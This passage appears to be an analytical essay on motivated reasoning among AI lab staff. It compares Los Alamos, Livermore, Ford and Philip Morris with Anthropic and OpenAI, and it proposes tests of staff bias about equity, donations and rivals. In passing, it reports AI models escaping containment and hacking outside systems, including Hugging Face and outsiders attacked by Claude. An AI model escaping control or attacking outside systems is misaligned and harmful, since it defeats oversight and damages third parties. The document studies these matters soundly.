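The fear of a German bomb was hard to dispel because a secret program might leave no visible signs. Late in 1944, however, a US intelligence team entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, according to The New York Review of Books. Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Miller calls him the only physicist to quit on ethical grounds.

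Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined mainly because of Germany. He says the reason they most often gave for staying was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others wanted to wait until the end of the war, because they believed the bomb could save many American lives by defeating Japan quickly. Still others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared that taking a stand would harm their careers. In Rotblat's view, all these people were a minority with a social conscience, and most of the scientists were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

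The scientists who stayed at Los Alamos could do so while accepting that Germany was out of the race. The race had brought them there, but by the time it ended their experiment was almost finished and Japan was still undefeated. In an interview transcript published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat said that the project's rationale gradually shifted from deterring a German attack to ending the war quickly. Groves already had the Soviets in mind. Work that begins as a race can therefore continue after the rival drops out, either because another rival takes its place or because people now have different reasons to finish. Staff at an AI lab with several competitors would find it even easier to name a new rival.

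These new reasons look like rationalization by one of Schwitzgebel and Ellis's criteria. But shortening the war with Japan was an important aim, and some scientists might have joined for that alone. Their wish to postpone the debate is more suspicious, because once the bomb test had succeeded, they would already have given most of the help they could have withheld.

The New York Review of Books reports that security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving the project, so he said he wanted to be nearer his family. A colleague with the same doubts would not have learned that anyone had acted on them.

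### Philip Morris and the smoker's choice

Cigarettes are sold to be smoked, so staff at Philip Morris could not say their product was safe as long as nobody used it. On April 14, 1994, William Campbell, the chief executive of the company's US tobacco business, told a House subcommittee that he believed nicotine was not addictive. The heads of other tobacco companies agreed, and also said they did not believe tobacco caused cancer. According to Washington Post Magazine's *Reengineering the Cig* (1999), many viewers thought the executives were lying.

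A few weeks earlier, The New York Times Magazine had published an article by Roger Rosenblatt, who had interviewed Philip Morris executives. In a passage quoted by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, he argues that tobacco people understood perfectly well that others held them accountable for the deaths, contrary to the popular idea that they must be in denial. They rejected the accusation, replying that cigarettes were legal, that the government that required the health warnings also subsidized tobacco farmers, and that they were really promoting freedom of choice.

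The freedom-of-choice argument makes the smoker responsible for the harm, which distinguishes it from hazard denial and comparative justification. It depends on denying addiction, since an addict's choice is not fully free. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris documents, cites an internal memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, warning that companies could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. The executives therefore had a strong legal motive to deny addiction, whatever they believed.

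Their statements in 1997 also followed the legal situation more closely than the medical evidence, which hardly changed between April and October. In April, the president of Philip Morris and three other tobacco executives said under oath that smoking cannot kill (*Tobacco Executives Swear Cigarettes Are Not Deadly*, The Seattle Times, 1997). Later that year, with Congress about to consider a $368.5 billion settlement, Philip Morris's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, conceded that cigarettes might have killed people (*CEO Says Cigarettes ‘Might Have’ Killed*, Los Angeles Times). In October, the company told a Senate committee that smoking was addictive under some definitions.

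Sworn testimony is thus a poor guide to what these executives believed, and even strong emotion is hard to interpret. The Roanoke Times reported that a tobacco executive burst into tears in a 1993 deposition when a lawyer asked him whether his denials were comparable to Holocaust denial. He may have felt guilty or deeply insulted.

Philip Morris's internal research provides more evidence about ordinary staff. In 1999 the company began a campaign called "Philip Morris in the 21st Century", which gave employees and the public a new account of the company. In a survey from around that time, staff of the US tobacco business rated the company strong on social responsibility, ethics and honesty, but rated senior managers as lacking credibility. So their good opinion of the company probably did not come mainly from believing what its leaders told them. It may have come from colleagues, from their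 own work, or from selection in who joined and stayed. Focus groups that included employees from the corporation's other businesses took a less favorable view, which fits any of these explanations.

The executives had more doubts than their public statements suggested. Between 2000 and 2002, as they tried to commit the company to social responsibility, they struggled to reconcile that commitment with the company's history and deadly product, and they questioned its purpose. These discussions were less public than a congressional hearing, so they are better evidence of what the executives thought. After years of lawsuits, though, the executives must have known that a court might read their papers.

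### Four workplaces compared

| Workplace | Belief about the danger | Why taking part seemed acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's recall office | Too few reports to act on; later, little worse than other small cars | The case did not meet the usual standard for a recall |
| Livermore | Catastrophic if anyone used the weapons, which nobody would | Deterrence prevents a worse war |
| Los Alamos | Enormous, which was why the weapon mattered | Germany might build one first; later, the war with Japan |
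| Philip Morris | Unproven, at least in public | The product is legal and smokers choose it |

Evidence could undermine hazard denial, but employees were not the first to give it up. It took a regulator to end the denial at Ford, and lawsuits and a possible settlement to end it at Philip Morris. Comparative justification was harder to dislodge. Only a nuclear war could have shown Livermore's scientists that deterrence was failing. At Los Alamos, almost everyone kept working even after the key premise turned out to be false. The argument that smokers choose their own risk would be of little use to an AI engineer who expects a catastrophe, because most of the people at risk would never have agreed to bear it.

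These accounts also depend on memory. Gioia wrote 17 years after leaving Ford and wondered whether his reflections were "personal revisionist history". Rotblat wrote four decades after leaving Los Alamos, and some of the conversations he drew on took place long after he left, when his colleagues knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima. Scientists explaining themselves after the war might easily have remembered more concern about American lives, or more hesitation, than they felt in 1944.

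Each witness also had an image to protect. Gioia attributes his conduct to scripts, a kinder explanation than cowardice, and admits that his analysis might look somewhat self-serving. Brown was defending his own laboratory. King and Rotblat had left, and like former staff of AI labs, they had some reason to think less of those who stayed. Rotblat deliberately left personal matters out of his essay, though he warned that they were not unimportant. His wife was in Poland, and James Chadwick, a senior British physicist on the project, wanted him to help revive the physics department at Liverpool, according to the CERN Courier. His principles may have been entirely sincere, but they may also have been easier for him to act on than for a colleague with nowhere to go.

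Gusterson had less to defend, but he couldn't watch the design work because it was secret, so he relied on interviews and on living in the town. MIT Technology Review's critic thought he was too reluctant to judge the scientists. The critic believed the scientists' investment in their work had blinded them, but conceded that they might be right.

The Pinto and cigarettes are well known because people died, and famous failures alone can't show how often the habits behind them mislead. Suppose a recall coordinator receives 1,000 files that contain little evidence, ten of which conceal a serious defect. If she sets them all aside, she is right 990 times, and nobody writes about those decisions. Her habit might still be a bad one if the ten defects kill enough people. Livermore is different because the disaster its critics feared has not happened. Gusterson could have recorded the same initiations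 and convictions whether deterrence was keeping the peace or the world was just lucky.

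## Predictions for AI lab staff and how to test them

When an engineer at an AI lab says her work is acceptable, outsiders can't tell from her statement alone whether she judged it correctly or talked herself into believing it. They face much the same problem with the Livermore scientists.

Watching a staff member's beliefs change is not enough to show whether her reasoning is motivated. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Herd, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that any pattern of changing beliefs that motivated reasoning could produce could also come from an unbiased person with different starting beliefs. The proof applies when researchers can only guess at what people want and what they believed beforehand. Researchers can get around this by measuring the starting beliefs or by assigning motives at random. They can rarely do either at an AI lab, so the most useful times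 to study staff are when their interests change but the evidence about the danger doesn't, or the reverse.

Research on other workplaces suggests eight predictions. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) makes three of them or comes close. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team there, and quit in the late summer of 2026. Where no one is named in the table, the prediction is an extrapolation from the research. An inference is rated strong if several kinds of evidence support it and the step from that evidence to an AI lab is short, even if the effect is small.

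| | Prediction | Inference | How staff could simply be right | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff admit the danger and defend taking part by comparison | Strong; Coxon says this of Anthropic | Their lab is the safest of those likely to build the technology | Most staff call the danger negligible, or want their lab to stop whatever rivals do |
| 2 | Distrust of rivals grows as staying ahead needs more justification | Weak; made by Zarkesh | Rivals have become more reckless | Staff trust rivals more after those rivals take costly safety steps |
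| 3 | Staff see weakened commitments as refinements | Weak; made in part by Zarkesh | The old commitments were badly designed | Staff recognize a weakening as readily at their own lab as at a rival |
| 4 | Confidence rises with share value, even among staff who have pledged shares to charity | Weak | The same good news raises the share price and makes the work safer | Staff with large and small holdings react alike to the same price rise |
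| 5 | Departures and fast hiring shift the average belief | Strong; a LessWrong post makes the part about hiring | The newcomers' estimates are closer to the truth | Newcomers, veterans and leavers give similar estimates |
| 6 | A safety team reassures colleagues who do other work | Weak | The team really makes the work safer | Colleagues' confidence depends on what the team finds, not on its existence |
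| 7 | Staff read incidents as fixable errors of process | Strong | The incidents are fixable errors of process | Staff judge their own lab's incidents as severely as a rival's |
| 8 | People who leave describe their old beliefs as motivated | Weak; Zarkesh says this of himself | The old beliefs were sound, and leavers now need to justify leaving | Most leavers still think their old reasons were good |

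Coxon's and Hubinger's remarks are already public, so any predictions written now will tend to fit them. A new survey, or evidence from labs other than Anthropic, would be a fairer test.

### Comparing the lab with its rivals

One prediction is that AI lab staff will admit their work is dangerous and still defend taking part. The best precedents are the staff of the nuclear weapons labs at Los Alamos and Livermore. Selective hiring should make this attitude more common at Anthropic, because the company talks about the danger so much. The prediction may fail at OpenAI if a LessWrong commenter was right that most employees there don't regard extinction as a serious prospect.

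The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that some AI workers are urging top executives to pause development. An employee who wants all the labs to pause together can still believe that her own lab should keep going until they do, but one who wants her lab to pause alone no longer justifies its work by comparing it with other labs.

The comparison may also be correct. In a June 2026 passage that Olson quotes, Anthropic wrote that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up. To learn whether staff really rely on this argument, someone could ask them how large a lead the lab would need before it slowed down. If an engineer says six months, then wants a year once the lab is six months ahead, she should be able to say what she has learned since her first answer.

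The prediction about growing distrust comes from Zarkesh. He argues that Anthropic justifies pushing ahead largely by not trusting others to lead, so the better it thinks of its competitors, the harder its own speed is to defend. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon similarly describes what sometimes feels like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. The mouse experiment gives the prediction some support, since participants could excuse themselves by expecting the worst of others. But it did not track participants' distrust over time, and the impressions of two former employees are weak evidence.

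Staff may also have good reasons to distrust a rival. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Staff's response to a rival's good behavior is therefore a better test of bias than their response to its bad behavior. OpenAI has since published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Labs normally guard these figures closely. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but adds that OpenAI may expect to gain from any agreement to slow down that uses this measure. If Anthropic's staff trust OpenAI no more than before, they may be biased, or they may suspect the same motive. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking staff in advance what a rival would have to do to earn their trust.

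### Revised commitments and incidents

The main reason to expect staff to see weakened commitments as refinements is Ashforth and Anand's incrementalism, in which each small step makes the next one easier to justify. Zarkesh describes such a sequence at Anthropic, which he says was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He says that the wish to stay ahead makes compromises easier to justify, but he does not say that staff mistook the compromises for improvements.

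Some revisions to a safety policy are improvements, because companies write their first commitments before anyone has tried to follow them. Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions could be an improvement, if pausing alone would only have let someone worse take the lead. A lab could show staff two versions of a policy, without names or dates, and ask which is stricter. It could also ask some staff to judge each revision in turn and others to compare the first version with the last. If the first group sees a series of improvements and the second sees a retreat, then staff who judge one revision at a time are missing the overall change.

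The prediction about incidents has stronger support, because people in the lawsuit, auditing and debating experiments all read unclear evidence in their own side's favor, and reports of AI incidents are often unclear. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a list of complaints about the company by one of its critics, Nathan Calvin. One complaint concerns a letter to Congress in which Anthropic wrote that incidents where its model Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back that claim.

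A misconfigured test can explain how a model reached outside systems, but not why it attacked them. An engineer could therefore be right that the test was misconfigured and still worry too little about the model.

Researchers could give staff an incident report with either their own lab's name or a rival's on it. In a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto, which Herd describes, people rated a scientific study's methods much lower if its results clashed with their politics than if they did not know the results. A lab could apply this by asking staff to approve an investigation's methods before they learn what it found. The process explanation implies that incidents of the same kind will stop once the lab has fixed the process. If the incidents continue and staff find a new process error each time, they may be giving that explanation out of habit.

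### Shares, including shares pledged to charity

Google employees became more optimistic about the company's projects the day after its share price rose. This is weak support for the prediction that rising share prices make AI lab staff more confident in their work, because the risk of missing a deadline is very different from the risk of a catastrophe.

The timing of share grants can approximate random assignment, which a lab probably won't use. In an invented example, a lab gives every new engineer $300,000 in shares. One joins when the price is $30 and receives 10,000 shares. Another joins a month later, after a new valuation has doubled the price, and receives 5,000. When the price reaches $90, the first engineer's shares are worth $900,000 and the second's $450,000, although they have done similar work and seen nearly the same evidence. If the engineer with the more valuable shares in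 such pairs is usually more confident that the work is acceptably safe, the shares are a likely cause. The test would fail if the higher price attracted a different kind of recruit.

Anthropic's value has changed fast enough to allow such comparisons. It reached $965 billion in May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and the shares listed in November at more than three times their April price.

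Staff confidence does not seem to have simply risen with wealth. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice president of research, who said in September that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a late-November report that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI have come to doubt that the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. These doubts suggest that any effect of rising wealth is weaker than the effect of alarming evidence, though staff might have been even more worried without the shares.

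A pledge to charity reduces an employee's personal stake, but she may also want the charity to do well. If she pledges a fraction d of her shares, and values a dollar for the charity at k times a dollar of her own, her interest in a higher share price is

1 − d + dk

of what it was when she planned to keep everything. With a pledge of 80 percent, she retains a fifth of her original interest if she cares nothing for the charity, three-fifths if she values its dollars half as much as her own, and all of it if she values them equally. The most generous donors would therefore lose the least motive to believe in the company. A good cause might even make that belief feel more justified, as it did for participants in Cusimano and Lombrozo's studies. This is only an argument about motives, though, and nobody seems to have measured what pledges do to beliefs. The prediction would be wrong about pledges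 if donors' confidence ignored the share price while that of similar colleagues followed it.

### Hiring, departures and the safety team

Hiring can change a lab's average estimate of risk more than departures do. Anthropic grew from about 940 people to 5,300 in less than two years. To illustrate with invented estimates, suppose that all 940 stayed and put the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent on average, while the newcomers put it at 8 percent. The company's average would fall from 20 percent to 10.1 percent without anyone changing their mind. If 100 of the original employees, with an average estimate of 40 percent, then resigned, the company's average would fall only to 9.6 percent.

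The resignations would get far more attention. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that several safety staff left major labs in the months before September 2026, but Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic. Hiring can also raise the average, so a lab would have to survey recruits on arrival and again each year to see which way the average moved.

The idea that a safety team reassures everyone else has less support. In corrupt organizations, dividing up the work lets people overlook the harm their combined work causes. In List and Momeni's experiment, workers cheated more after hearing about their employer's charity. Neither finding involved a safety team. An engineer whom a safety team reassures may simply trust competent colleagues, as an airline passenger trusts the mechanics without reading their reports. Her trust is more reasonable if the team can stop a release,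 as mechanics can ground a plane.

A lab could ask engineers outside the safety team what the team's latest serious finding was and whether it has ever delayed a model. If the engineers are equally confident whatever their answers, the team's existence is probably what reassures them. Zarkesh mentions that Anthropic recently moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers into safety work. The company could check whether the remaining capabilities researchers became calmer before the new teams had found anything.

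### What people say after leaving

Zarkesh writes that he did not fully appreciate how motivated his own reasoning had been until he left Anthropic. Others may not realize this even after they leave. Gioia, for example, still believed for years after leaving Ford that he had voted correctly on the Pinto.

People may also confess to something other than misjudging the danger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quotes Mrinank Sharma saying he had seen within himself how hard it is to let values govern actions. A person can have that difficulty while seeing the danger clearly. A fair test would put the same neutral questions to everyone who leaves, including people who move to another lab and never write an essay about leaving.

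### Does a motive say anything about the truth?

One objection to all these predictions is that explaining a belief by its motive doesn't show whether the belief is true. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) describes how David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to shape regulation in the company's favor. Even if Sacks had been right about the motive, AI might still be dangerous. Albergotti concluded that Clark was sincere, but that doesn't show that AI is dangerous either.

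The objection is correct when an engineer publishes an argument that others can check, because her shares have no bearing on whether the argument holds. But a lab's staff often rely on unreleased models and private tests, so outsiders must decide how far to trust what they say. That depends partly on how likely the staff would be to say the same thing if it were false.

### How much the staff's word is worth

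Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employee would call the work acceptable 95 percent of the time if it is acceptable and 60 percent of the time if it is not. If she calls it acceptable, an outsider should multiply the odds that it is by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If she says it is not acceptable, the outsider should multiply those odds by 0.05/0.40, or one-eighth.

| Outsider's initial estimate that the work is acceptable | After the employee says it is | After the employee says it is not |
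|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 28 percent | 3 percent |
| 50 percent | 61 percent | 11 percent |
| 80 percent | 86 percent | 33 percent |

The outsider should become slightly more confident that the work is acceptable if the employee approves of it, and much less confident if she disapproves. If she were less biased, and would approve of unacceptable work only 20 percent of the time, her approval would raise an estimate of 50 percent to 83 percent. If she would approve 95 percent of the time whether or not the work was acceptable, her approval would leave the estimate at 50 percent. A motive to approve can make her approval uninformative, but it does not make her approval evidence that the work is unacceptable.

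Approval from many employees is harder to interpret. If ten of them formed their opinions independently and all approved, an estimate of 50 percent should rise to 99 percent. But they work in the same office, have a financial stake in the same company and rely on many of the same sources. Herd describes the risk of double-counting, in which people treat each other's opinions as fresh evidence even though those opinions have a common origin. If all ten had adopted the view of one respected colleague, their approval would provide no more evidence than hers alone, and the estimate should rise only to 61 percent.

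Departures can also make a survey less informative. Suppose the work is unacceptable and 40 out of 100 employees say so. If 35 of those 40 resign, 60 of the remaining 65 employees, or 92 percent, will call the work acceptable. That is close to the 95 percent an outsider would expect if the work were acceptable.

Nobody knows how accurately lab staff judge safety, but comparing their forecasts with outcomes could help narrow it down. In *AI #191*, thezvi mentions that 58 percent of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2027, and argues that the figure should have been over 95 percent. Staff were therefore less optimistic about their product than one outsider on this question, but a single forecast about a discovery is weak evidence of how they judge danger. If a lab asked its staff dozens of questions about whether particular safeguards would hold, outsiders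 could see how often staff expected a safeguard to hold and it then failed.

### Applying the same test to critics

Critics have reputations and funding at stake too. Herd points out that motivated reasoning can come from wanting a bright future, but also from seeing oneself as farsighted or willing to face doom. A critic who has warned of disaster for ten years would find it awkward to say that the labs have the problem under control, and an organization that raises money by warning of disaster might lose funding if it said so.

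If a critic would condemn unacceptable work 95 percent of the time and acceptable work 60 percent of the time, her condemnation should lower an outsider's estimate of the probability that the work is acceptable from 50 percent to 39 percent. An employee's approval would exactly offset her condemnation. If she called the work acceptable instead, the estimate should rise from 50 percent to 89 percent.

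Money can also give critics a reason to go easy on a lab. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn have both funded AI safety research and invested in Anthropic (LessWrong thread, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*), so a researcher who depends on their grants might have a reason to soften criticism of the company. Coxon has mixed interests. He left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares there had vested, but Axios reports that he still has equity in OpenAI. His attack on OpenAI therefore went against his financial interest, though it also brought him more than 150 million views.

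An honest critic and an honest employee can also disagree because they divide up the question differently. Herd compares two analyses from 2022. Joe Carlsmith listed six steps that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and estimated the risk at about 5 percent. Nate Soares listed three conditions that must all hold to avoid one, and put the risk above 90 percent. With invented numbers, six steps at 60 percent each give a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, while three conditions at 45 percent each give a 91 percent chance. The individual probabilities look moderate in both cases, and most of the difference comes from whether the analyst multiplies the steps to catastrophe or the conditions for avoiding it. Herd also makes a rough estimate, based partly on several guesses, that bias might move a careful scientist who should be at 50 percent to 69 percent. Two such scientists biased in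 opposite directions would then be at 69 and 31 percent, without either being dishonest.

Several of the predictions for staff have a counterpart for critics. For example, a critic may see every sacrifice by a lab as publicity, much as an employee may see every incident as a process error. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's complaints with a list of costly choices, such as delaying a model called Mythos and not selling to companies based in China. He added that anyone could suggest an ulterior motive for each of them. thezvi accepts that the choices were costly but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. A critic can guard against dismissing every sacrifice by naming in advance a step that would change her mind.

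Zarkesh says Anthropic's net impact is hard to justify, yet he gives it a lot of credit for bringing in external evaluators and delaying its next large training run. Because these concessions weaken his own case, outsiders have more reason to believe them than to believe his complaints.

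## What company documents show about mission, equity, rivals and hiring

The eight predictions only make sense if lab staff hear about a mission, own shares, worry about rivals and pass through selective hiring. Company documents are a good place to check this because they show what a lab tells and pays its staff, but not what the staff believe. An engineer may never have read her employer's safety policy.

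Anthropic has disclosed much more than most of its rivals, because US law requires a company to describe itself in detail before it sells shares to the public. A condition that appears only in Anthropic's documents may therefore also exist at labs that have published less. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Its shares began trading on November 19 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

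### Humanity and extinction in a share prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law requires it to balance that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people it affects. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose" in the 318-page filing and quotes Anthropic's warning that it cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose.

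An employee who sells software to businesses works for a company that formally describes its business as a service to humanity, which is mission framing whether or not the description is accurate.

Anthropic also lists its culture among its advantages. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a draft of the filing describes a place where AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". An engineer who accepts this can think of making Claude more capable as safety work. This is partly true, because researchers need powerful models to study how powerful models fail. But safety can also require holding a model back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company had its Mythos models in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In his reply to Nathan Calvin's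 complaints, which thezvi reproduces, he estimates that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by waiting.

The phrase is relevant to the prediction that a safety team reassures colleagues who do other work. If capability and safety always help each other, those colleagues have little reason to ask what the safety team has found. A lab could ask them for an example of the two conflicting, since someone who can name one is probably not just repeating the company's description of itself.

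In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks "if not developed and deployed responsibly". A reader could take this to mean that the risk comes from other companies' AI, although Anthropic adds that its own efforts to reduce the risk may fail. In a commentary on the filing, thezvi complains that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic downplays the danger quite a lot. The phrase "could pose" is vague enough to suit both someone who puts the risk at one in 10,000 and someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent.

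A prospectus is also a legal document, and investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out, so naming one more risk is usually safer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that the filing lists extinction in the same part as risks involving the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. A company selling shares has a legal motive to admit a danger, unlike the tobacco executives of 1994, who had a strong legal motive to deny one. The admission is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic is afraid. It still supports the prediction that staff will admit the danger and defend taking part by comparing it with the alternatives, because they would find it awkward to call a danger negligible after their employer has reported it to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

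### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees that could compromise that duty. It also worried that the last stage of work on human-level AI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to succeeding first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

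This treats a careful rival's lead as a reason to stop, which is the opposite of a race narrative. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time. It created a for-profit arm in 2019, which became a public benefit corporation in 2025, and it was still competing with Anthropic in late 2026.

OpenAI may not have broken its promise. The clause applies only if OpenAI considers the rival value-aligned and careful, so an employee who thinks poorly of Anthropic can conclude that it has never applied. Distrust of rivals would then let a company avoid its own commitment, which is a more specific version of the prediction that distrust grows as a company needs more justification for staying ahead. But OpenAI's staff may be right that no rival qualifies. The clause also seems to assume one clear front-runner, and if five labs are racing, helping one would not end the race.

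Researchers could also use the Charter to test the prediction that staff see weakened commitments as refinements. They could ask OpenAI employees whether the clause still binds the company and which rival would come closest to triggering it. If most had never heard of the clause, they are unlikely to have persuaded themselves that dropping it was an improvement.

### Donations that grow with the share price

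OpenAI's Charter treated employees' financial interests as something to minimize. Anthropic encourages staff to give away part of theirs. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of them take part in the company's donation program. Anthropic adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges to charity, and one for each share a newer employee pledges. The paper cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock. If half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees participate, that averages nearly $9 million each, although a few early employees probably account for much of it.

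*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the matching added a $2.0 billion charge to Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026. Without that charge, the company would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. Anthropic pays the match in shares, so the charge used no cash.

Matching changes the earlier calculation of how much a donor still wants the share price to rise. With d as the fraction she pledges, k as the relative value of the charity's dollar, and m as the number of shares Anthropic adds for each one pledged, her interest in a higher price is

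1 − d + dk(1 + m)

of what it was when she planned to keep everything. The table applies this to an employee who pledges half her shares.

| Value she puts on the charity's dollar | No match | 1-for-1 match | 3-for-1 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter of her own dollar | 63% | 75% | 100% |
| Half of her own dollar | 75% | 100% | 150% |
| The same as her own dollar | 100% | 150% | 250% |

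With a 3-for-1 match, an employee who values a dollar for the charity half as much as a dollar of her own ends up with one and a half times her original interest in the share price. An employee who values it less than a quarter as much has little reason to pledge, because the four dollars the charity receives would matter less to her than the one she gives up. So most employees who pledge keep the same interest in the share price or gain a greater one. The exceptions would be those who pledge for another reason, such as wanting their colleagues' approval.

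This strengthens the prediction that confidence rises with share value even among staff who have pledged shares. Comparing staff on the two match rates could test it. Two engineers who joined a few weeks apart, on either side of the cut-off, could have similar jobs and pledges but very different amounts of charity money at stake. If price rises consistently increased confidence that the work was safe more among engineers with the 3-for-1 match than among the others, their pledges would be a likely cause.

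The company's own giving depends on the share price too. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. TechCrunch reports that the baseline is the offering price of $83, which puts the first step at about $124.50. If the board then added the full amount, the fund would hold 7 percent of the company and be worth 2.1 times as much as at the offering price. An employee could reasonably see a higher share price as good for the public, which makes it harder to tell whether she is pleased for the public or for herself.

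The founders can withdraw their pledges. Canelakes quotes the prospectus, which describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders holds between 241 and 245 million shares, so each could still decide not to give away roughly $16 billion at the offering price. Their interest in charity seems to predate the money. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) retells co-founder Jared Kaplan's story that he and Amodei, as doctoral students, spent a car ride discussing which causes could do the most good. However, Kaplan told the story in 2025, when he already had reason to remember himself as charitable.

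Employees' donations could also influence outsiders' judgment. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that TechCrunch expects much of the money to go to AI safety research and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Funding for some of the people who study and criticize the labs may then depend on Anthropic's share price. This has mostly not happened yet, because the lock-up still covers most of the employees' shares.

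### Shares that staff could not easily sell

Anthropic had also bought back shares from staff in 2025, before the tender offer of April 2026. Employees who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The buyback price valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and the offering price in November 2026 valued it at about 24 times as much. Each share rose by less than that because Anthropic issued new shares between the two dates. Still, employees who sold because they were cautious did worse than colleagues who kept all their shares, and those colleagues may now credit their own judgment for a gain that came from luck.

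The shares fell from $111.50 at the opening to $87.64 at the close of the third trading session, so an employee with 10,000 of them lost about $239,000 on paper. Much of that fall probably came from investors working out what a new stock was worth, and had little to do with whether AI had become more dangerous. If a survey in such a week found that staff became less confident in the safety of their work as the price fell, that would support the prediction about share value.

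The same survey should find a weaker effect at Google DeepMind or Meta. Staff there receive shares in large companies that earn most of their money from advertising, so their wealth depends much less on AI.

### Votes for pledged shares

Employees also gain votes by pledging shares to charity. Anthropic has created Class E stock for employees other than the founders. It pays nothing and carries votes only on certain matters. According to thezvi, the number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged.

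These votes could matter in a dispute over safety. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, can elect and remove most of Anthropic's directors. The founders control 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters through a single share, and thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them.

Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", so it evidently accepts that owning shares can affect people's judgment. Giving votes to employees who have pledged shares may come from the same idea. But a pledge with a 3-for-1 match usually does not reduce an employee's interest in a high share price. She may be less inclined to fool herself if the money will go to a malaria charity than if it will buy her a bigger house. However, Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants thought a moral reason made a hopeful belief more justified.

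The arrangement also favors people who joined early, because they tend to have far more shares to pledge. Someone who pledged 500,000 shares would have about 100 times as many votes as a newcomer who pledged 5,000. This matters for the prediction that departures and fast hiring shift the average belief. Newcomers now make up most of the staff, so a staff survey could produce a very different result from a vote weighted by pledged shares.

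### What leaving OpenAI could cost

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision. OpenAI told former employees it would release them from the agreements.

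Employees can normally keep their vested shares when they leave, but these agreements put those shares at risk. If a former employee owned $2 million in vested shares and thought there was a 10 percent chance of losing them if she refused to sign, she would expect refusing to cost her $200,000 on average, even if OpenAI did not intend to carry out the threat.

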